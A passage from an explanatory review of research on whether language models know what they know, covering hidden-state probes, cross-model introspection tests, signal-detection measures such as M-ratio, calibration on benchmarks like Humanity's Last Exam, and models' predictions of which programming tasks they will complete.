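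Another control is a predictor that sees only the question and can't answer it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a study of hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers of a model's network produce as it reads a question. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction about that model from a different model's hidden states, and another set to make it from the output of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for purposes such as search and doesn't answer questions.

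Across full sets of questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did not predict its success reliably better than probes on another model's. Even the embedding model did as well in maths and only slightly worse on factual questions. Much of what predicts success can therefore be found in the question itself.

### Testing only where models differ

The models may still have some self-knowledge that these results don't show. The models that Ashuach and colleagues tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On those questions, anything that predicts whether one model will succeed also predicts whether the other will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

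The probes on a model's own hidden states now had a consistent advantage on factual questions, but still had none in maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on which facts a particular model can recall, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. Consistent with this explanation, the factual advantage first appears about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grows in later layers, where earlier research has located the recall of facts.

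The advantage is small, though. For Google's Gemma-2-9B on the TriviaQA question set, the published differences imply that the probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of about 0.75 over all questions. On the disputed questions, this fell to about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the best outside probe. These are averages over the layers. At the best layer, the two probes scored about 0.56 and 0.48 on the disputed questions.

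The comparison is also biased against the outside probes. On a disputed question, if the other model succeeds, the first one must have failed. Any sign in the other model's hidden states that it will succeed therefore pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction, which may be why 0.48 is slightly below chance. This bias could exaggerate the gap on factual questions, although such a signal would also be information specific to one model. The maths comparison had the same bias but showed no gap, which makes the negative result there more convincing.

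A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network. The model may not use it when it states its confidence. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), though one model with 32 billion showed a similar pattern.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

When the task is to predict a model's behaviour instead of its correctness, an outside predictor gains nothing from knowing the right answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this approach to look for introspection, which they define as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from training data. They asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and asked whether they would choose the option that favours wealth. Asking about a property of the response prevents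 the model from simply responding to the prompt inside the question.

In the test, the researchers first run a model, M1, on many prompts and record what it does. They fine-tune M1 on 30,000 questions about this behaviour, with the correct answers. They then fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same questions and answers, so that it also learns how M1 behaves. Both models then predict what M1 will do on sets of prompts that neither saw in training. They must answer without writing out any reasoning.

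Each model was clearly better at predicting itself:

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

This pattern holds in both directions, so general ability can't explain it. Nor can a shortage of examples, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Models' ability to predict themselves did depend on training, however. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time, slightly better than always giving the most common answer. An older model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of less than one percentage point even after training.

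After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, it might have relied on memorised habits instead of using internal information. To check this, they trained it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour but included no questions about the new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then works out the property it is asked about from the simulation.

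This explanation would also fit the failures. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long response, such as what they would name the main character in a story. A model probably can't simulate a whole story before producing its first word. The self-prediction advantage also disappeared when models had to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

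A model can't tell whether an answer is right just by simulating it, because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, correctness depends on facts to which the model has no direct access. They speculate that a model could use the probability of its simulated answer as its confidence, so an answer it would give with 80% probability gets 80% confidence. They also suggest cross-prediction as a test of whether models know what they know, and describe Kadavath and colleagues' early results on this as mixed but generally positive. Xiao and colleagues, using much newer models, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. So the evidence that models have special access to their own behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they have it to their own correctness.

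### Objections to the cross-prediction test

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. GPT-4o and Llama were trained differently, so GPT-4o may struggle to imitate Llama for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as the same model retrained from a different random starting point.

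Researchers tested 21 open models for introspection by comparing each model with similar ones. For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, they measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability and asked it directly which was better. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers analysed the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Replies did match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

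This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and they asked about grammar instead of hypothetical behaviour. Neither study ran the decisive test, which would be to fine-tune a near-twin on M1's behaviour and see whether M1 still predicted itself better.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a position in between. It accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, but it does not treat the results as evidence that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. On this reading, M1 predicts itself well because it makes the prediction with the same network that produces the behaviour, much as someone can predict their own taste in music by imagining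 a song.

Another control would help in interpreting the confidence a model states after answering. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies it to a model's judgements of its own temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks words. In the first condition, a model writes a sentence and then judges the temperature at which it wrote it. In the second, the same model judges the temperature from only the prompt and the finished sentence, and in the third, a different model does so. If the model is more accurate in the first condition than in the other two, that would suggest it has access to something about the act of writing. If it beats the different model in both of the first two conditions, it might only be recognising its own style.

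*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

### Accuracy as a second confound

AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy, even when a model gets no better at judging its answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. Suppose a model has to say whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. The theory treats the evidence in each sentence as a point on a line. The model answers "deleted" if the point is on one side of a threshold and "intact" if it is on the other. Points from the two kinds of sentence form overlapping bell curves, and the distance between the centres of the curves is called d′ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations:

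d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. If the model answers "deleted" for 84% of the altered sentences and 16% of the intact ones, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far each point is from the threshold. When d′ is large, most correct answers are far from the threshold and most errors are close to it, so confidence separates them well. With a d′ of 1, an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 3, it is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.90. The observer uses all its evidence in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from the task.

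Researchers can choose tasks so that every model succeeds half the time, or they can adjust the score. The usual adjustment in psychology is meta-d′, the value of d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the model gave. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information available in the original decision. At 0.5, they are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the d′.

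Servajean and Servajean argue for using this measure on AI systems. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: judging whether a text was positive or negative, judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and spotting a missing "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials per task. GPT-5's results show what the adjustment does:

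| GPT-5's task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 seems much better at judging its answers about sentiment than its answers about speech and writing when measured by AUROC, but about equally good at both when measured by M-ratio. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment (0.80) than Mistral had on speech and writing (0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77). M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 across all models and tasks, so every model left some information unused.

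The adjustment isn't perfect. Servajean and Servajean note recent work showing that the M-ratio still depends partly on task performance and on a general tendency towards high confidence. The theory also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide.

A high M-ratio doesn't prove that a model has self-knowledge. A film review that expresses mixed feelings is hard for any model to classify, and a model that detected the mixed feelings could give useful confidence ratings without knowing anything specific to itself. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the model's ratings with those of another model on the same sentences.

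### Metacognitive information for open questions

The M-ratio requires a choice between two answers, and an open question such as "Who painted this?" offers no such pair from which to calculate d′. Cacioli shows that treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories doesn't solve this, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio stays close to 1 whatever the model does. In his data, the remaining differences in the ratio almost exactly followed how spread out confidence was for right answers relative to wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean also warn that relabelling may break the method's assumptions, so the two papers mostly disagree about how widely to use the M-ratio, not about whether it is sound for two-way tasks.

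For open questions, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 2023:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. With success rate s, it is −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s). I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, or how much seeing the confidence reduces this uncertainty.

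In the ten tasks used earlier to compare calibration scores, the success rate of 0.6 gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. System A always states 0.6, so its confidence removes no uncertainty and it scores 0. System B gives 0.9 to its successes and 0.7 to its failures, which removes all the uncertainty, so it scores 1. If B gave one of its successes 0.7 instead, the five tasks at 0.7 would include one success and four failures. An average of 0.36 bits of uncertainty would remain, and B would score 0.63. Like the resolution term of the Brier score, this measure would also give a perfect score to a system whose confidence was exactly backwards.

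Dividing by the entropy adjusts for the success rate but not for how much evidence the model had. The ideal observers described above would score about 0.06 with a d′ of 1 and about 0.32 with a d′ of 3, although both would have an M-ratio of 1. So metacognitive information doesn't require a two-way choice, but it still has the confound that the M-ratio was designed to address. In Cacioli's results, metacognitive information ranks the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions.

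### How a grading error created a finding

Cacioli applied the measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. He measured confidence as the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer, so the results may not apply to the confidence a model states when asked. Because chance patterns push estimates of mutual information upward, he shuffled the confidences 2,000 times and subtracted the score that shuffling produced.

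The first two versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation between accuracy and efficiency, in which the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed. The third version, from July 2026, withdraws this. The program that graded the answers had compared each one with a list of accepted answers, and it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained an accepted answer, which raised its agreement with human graders from 0.76 to 0.86. The results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1 changed as follows:

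| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Metacognitive information, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 |

Mistral's results changed most. It had seemed to be the least accurate of the four models but to have the most informative confidence, and it now ranks third on informativeness. A plausible reason is that the average log-probability differed between short and long answers. Confidence would then have predicted an answer's length, and because the grader's errors also varied with length, confidence would have seemed to predict correctness.

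The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and is now zero on Natural Questions. The original pattern was fragile even without the grading error. Four models fall into a perfect inverse order by chance one time in 24, and this order depended on a 0.1-percentage-point difference in accuracy between Mistral and Llama-3-8B-Base.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of three of the same models, had already found signs of the problem. A human check showed that the grader failed to recognize about 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argued that this lowered every score uniformly and left the order of the conditions unchanged, because a model's answers are similarly wordy at every temperature. This is reasonable when comparing a model with itself, but it fails when one model is much wordier than another.

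Several findings held under the new grading. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. For three of the four, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but hardly changed metacognitive information. The measure also matched how much accuracy each model would gain by declining the half of the questions on which it was least confident. Llama-3-8B-Base would improve from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma would gain least but still be more accurate than Llama, so a user choosing between the two would get more right answers from Gemma, even though its confidence is less informative.

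These figures may change again. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program still rejected were right, and this error rate differed between models by a factor of up to 2.4. The two-way tasks that Servajean and Servajean used largely avoid this problem, because a program only has to check which of two labels the model chose.

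## How well do models judge their own answers to questions?

Questions with known answers are convenient for measuring self-knowledge because a program can grade thousands of answers and compare each grade with the model's confidence. Researchers can read that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or ask the model to state it as a number.

The first studies used probabilities. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2. For each multiple-choice question, they took the probability that a model assigned to the text of each option and rescaled them to add up to 1. Their main model, UnifiedQA, was a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. It got 77% right on a mixture of multiple-choice sets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095, and 44% right on a harder set, with an ECE of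 0.222. These ECEs cover every option, including the ones the model rejected, so they aren't directly comparable with most later ones.

Most of the probabilities UnifiedQA gave to answers were close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it put almost all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis. The probabilities also depended on an answer's wording. In one example, the correct answer had a probability of 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated".

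Jiang and colleagues reduced calibration error without improving the model's accuracy. On the harder set, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one fine-tuned version from 0.144 to 0.075, while accuracy stayed at 43.1%. A version of UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters was more accurate and better calibrated than the one with 3 billion.

### P(True): asking a model whether its answer is right

Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration two years later, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. This was partly because they gave each option a letter and had the model reply with the letter alone, so the wording of an option no longer affected its probability. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole option, and when they replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

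A multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can judge an answer on its own merits, using a measure they call P(True). The model first answers an open question at temperature 1. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A).

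Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples in the prompt, it was reasonably well calibrated on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

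Judgements also improved when the model saw five of its own answers to a question before judging one of them. If three of the five agree, the shared answer is more likely to be right. The gain was smaller for programs and worked solutions, which rarely match word for word.

Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than those of larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble judging its own answers because they may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong. A model that answers wrongly because of an error in what it has learned will probably make the same error when it checks the answer.

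### P(IK): predicting whether the model knows

To measure P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", a model is given only a question and predicts whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to do this. For each question, they collected 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label.

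The target for P(IK) is a success rate, so it can be high for reasons that hardly count as knowledge. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 0.75.

The researchers trained one 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia questions and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

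| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) only partly generalized to new kinds of question. After training on trivia, the model was even better at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to answer them correctly than at ranking trivia questions, perhaps because long sums are visibly harder than short ones. But its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because its probabilities were badly calibrated. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by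 always giving 50%. On GSM8K, training on more kinds of question improved both its ranking and its Brier score, but made the model overconfident, where before it had been mostly underconfident.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had included no such cases. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. For maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK), hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

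Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, measured more than question difficulty. They compared two models with the same design but different training text. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463, compared with 0.408 on questions that only model B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. In a second experiment, they trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. B predicted itself better than A predicted B, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846, but both predicted A equally well, at 0.863. So P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model. Ashuach and colleagues later found a similarly small advantage for self-prediction on factual questions by examining hidden states.

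### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

Users of a chatbot usually see only the confidence it states. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured stated confidence in 11 models, all from before 2026, ranging from small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance.

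On most of the six question sets, the models reasoned briefly, answered and then gave a probability that they were right. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The gap varied widely between sets, as these averages over the 11 models show:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% |
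| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52% | 69% |

Unlike the others, HaluEval uses a prompt that gives the model a ready-made answer, describes it as the model's own and asks how likely it is to be right. The researchers made about half of these answers false, so the 52% reflects their choice rather than any model's ability.

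The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of questions. BoolQ and HaluEval make up about two-thirds of the study's questions, and a test with more school science might have shown little or no overconfidence.

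A set of questions can also be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was 86% confident and got 36% right, while o3 was 82% confident and got 97% right. This comparison uses only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped every question for which any model's reply was unusable.

The usual explanation for the hard-easy effect is that confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence equals its accuracy at 80%, and changes by 5 points for every 10-point change in accuracy. Its confidence will be 88% on a question set where it gets 96% right, and 60% on a set where it gets 40% right. It is then underconfident on the first set and overconfident on the second, even though it has no general tendency toward overconfidence. The limits of the scale add to the effect, because a model that gets 96% right can't be overconfident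 by more than 4 points.

### Changing the difficulty without changing the task

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and may give an age the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the age at which he will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The question is easy if the man has already reached 80 and the margin is 20 years, and very hard if the question gives only his sex and the margin is one year.

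Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability that a guess is right. If the model guesses that a man will die at 78, with a margin of 5 years, the researchers add up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83, given that he reached 25. They define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right.

With a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, and their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and had a 92.0% chance. Five of the models illustrate how much the effect varied:

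| Model | Chance of being right | Confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 in effect gave about 80% whatever the margin. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so all five models guessed almost as well as possible and differed mainly in how well they judged their chances of being right.

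The average slope was 0.17 for the five models that the study classes as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six it classes as chat models. Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference, because the chat group includes the oldest and smallest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study puts in the chat group, had a slope of 0.19, the same as o3.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found strong evidence in only one of the 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was also well calibrated. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed every reply with signs of memorisation.

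Good calibration on LifeEval is still weak evidence of self-knowledge, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from people dying at different ages and very little from the model's own mistakes. A model that knows how widely lifespans vary can state accurate probabilities without knowing anything about itself. The task is better at identifying models, such as Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changes even when the question makes the difficulty plain.

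### Calibration figures on benchmark leaderboards

Some benchmarks measure calibration as well as accuracy. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers released in 2024, asks models for a percentage confidence with each answer and compares it with how often they are right. It also tests calibration without stated confidence, by asking each question 100 times and checking whether the answers a model repeats more often are more likely to be correct.

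Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a much harder test, which now has 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Models give an answer and a confidence, and a second model compares the answer with the official one. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and also reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. In percentage points, its figures for some of the models released in 2025 and 2026 are:

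| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

The highest-ranked entry on the leaderboard answers 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is marked as new, answers 46.1% correctly and has no published calibration error.

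When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Scale Labs calls this strong evidence that models make up answers. But the way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates the calibration error. A question with an exact answer was included only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of only those 200, the model would be 80% confident and always wrong. Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes. The figures are still evidence that the early models judged their own answers poorly, because a model that could recognise its own errors would have had low confidence on most of the questions that passed the filter.

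Mistakes in the official answers have a similar effect, because a model that is confident and right gets marked as confident and wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this. A corrected version of the test, HLE-Rolling, now exists alongside the original.

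### Why calibration error falls as accuracy rises

If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is 85 points when 5% of its answers are correct and 45 points when 45% are correct. The error almost halves only because more of its answers are correct, and its confidence still doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam fits this description. The 53 leaderboard entries with a published calibration error fall into three groups by accuracy, with these averages:

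| Accuracy | Entries | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18 | 61 | 79 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41 | 45 | 86 |

A model's average confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and its RMS calibration error, because that error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Between the least and most accurate groups, the error fell by 35 points and accuracy rose by 35, as would happen if average confidence had stayed the same. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the error fell by 11 points and accuracy rose by 13. In both cases, the fall in error is therefore only weak evidence of better self-knowledge.

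A model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. If its confidence matches its accuracy, its calibration error will be small on both easy and hard tasks. Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence by the probabilities models gave to lettered answer options, and found no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests.

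Comparing models with the same accuracy removes much of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51 at an accuracy of 46.4%, and another entry on the leaderboard has an error of 20 at 46.5%. The second model's average confidence can't be above about 67%, which is lower than that of a model that gives 90% confidence every time. It might also be better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but it could get the same calibration error by giving 66% confidence on every question. The AUROC would show whether it is better, but the leaderboard doesn't include it.

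General caution can lower a model's calibration error on a hard test and raise it on an easy one. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 11 models on BoolQ and HaluEval, where most of the others were too confident. It had the highest ECE on SciQ, where it got 98% right but was only 83% confident.

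## Can models predict which tasks they will complete?

Most of the confidence figures so far are for answers a model has already given. Barkan and colleagues studied confidence before and during an attempt, in three experiments on programming tasks. They used models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Confidence before a single programming task

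The 1,140 short programming tasks in Experiment 1 come from BigCodeBench. Each requires one Python function that passes all of the task's tests. The instructions tell the model not to solve the problem yet and to reply with only a percentage. They also warn that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their confidence carried some information about which tasks they would solve. To see whether more capable models judge themselves better, Barkan and colleagues ordered each family by its average score on four benchmarks:

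| Family | Overconfidence in more capable models | AUROC in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | No trend | No trend |
| GPT | No trend | No trend |
| Claude | Lower in each successive model | Appears to improve |

Claude's AUROC improved from a low starting point, and most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

An example with GPT-4.1 gives a sense of how weak the ranking is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a forum post that came out five months before the paper, imagine that the model can solve half the tasks on offer and gains or loses $1 on each one it attempts. With the best possible cut-off on its stated confidence, it would make about 10 cents per task. A model with perfect foresight would make 50. If a model attempts a share h of the tasks it can solve and a share f of those it can't, its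 average profit in dollars is:

profit = (h − f) / 2

A profit of 10 cents means h is only 20 percentage points higher than f, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

The Claude trend may partly reflect newer models being better at programming. Overconfidence falls when a newer model solves more tasks and states the same confidence as before, and AUROC tends to rise with accuracy. The trend also comes from a handful of models from one company. In the forum post, which covered five models per family, more capable models were no better at using their estimates in eight of nine comparisons, with Claude again the exception.

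### Learning from nine contracts

In Experiment 2, a model plays a software contractor and is offered nine contracts in sequence. For each, it states how likely it is to succeed and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code, is told whether the code worked, and gains or loses $1. All of this stays in the conversation, so the model can learn from it. Declined contracts bring no feedback, so a model that declines more often gets less evidence about its ability.

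Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Solvable and unsolvable tasks can appear in 2⁹ = 512 different orders across nine offers. The researchers used each order once and filled it with randomly chosen tasks. A model that accepted all nine offers, or declined all nine, would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its successes and failures perfectly would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine contracts.

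This design leaves out the 676 tasks on which the models differed. Without them, a model could get a perfect score just by judging difficulty, so the experiment can't show whether a model knows anything specific to itself. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the set was complete, and for them the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit the pattern. Some of the 193 failures may also have causes that a model can't see in advance, such as a test that rejects correct code. High confidence on those tasks would be less unreasonable than it looks. The experiment does test whether models change their estimates and choices after failing.

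GPT-4.1's average confidence stayed about the same from the first contract to the ninth. It kept accepting nearly as many offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less confident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right share, and its profit rose.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more, but its AUROC did not improve, so it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The formula above shows how this can happen. A model that accepts every task has h = f = 1 and earns nothing. If it becomes more cautious and accepts, say, 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents per contract. It may still rank the tasks in the same order and have changed only its cut-off for accepting them.

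The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much larger profits by the ninth contract, again with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. In several smaller models, AUROC fell as the conversation grew longer. Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with average confidence above 50% although half of the contracts were unsolvable.

The instructions encouraged caution by describing some contracts as very challenging and failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. A model could therefore decline more offers because of the instructions, without having learned from its own record. But every model had the same instructions, and GPT-4.1 barely reacted to them.

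### Rational choices from inflated estimates

A model could lose money because its confidence is too high, or because it ignores its confidence when deciding whether to accept a contract. To test which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much it had won or lost so far, then looked for the confidence cut-off in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For all the models, these cut-offs reproduced nearly every decision.

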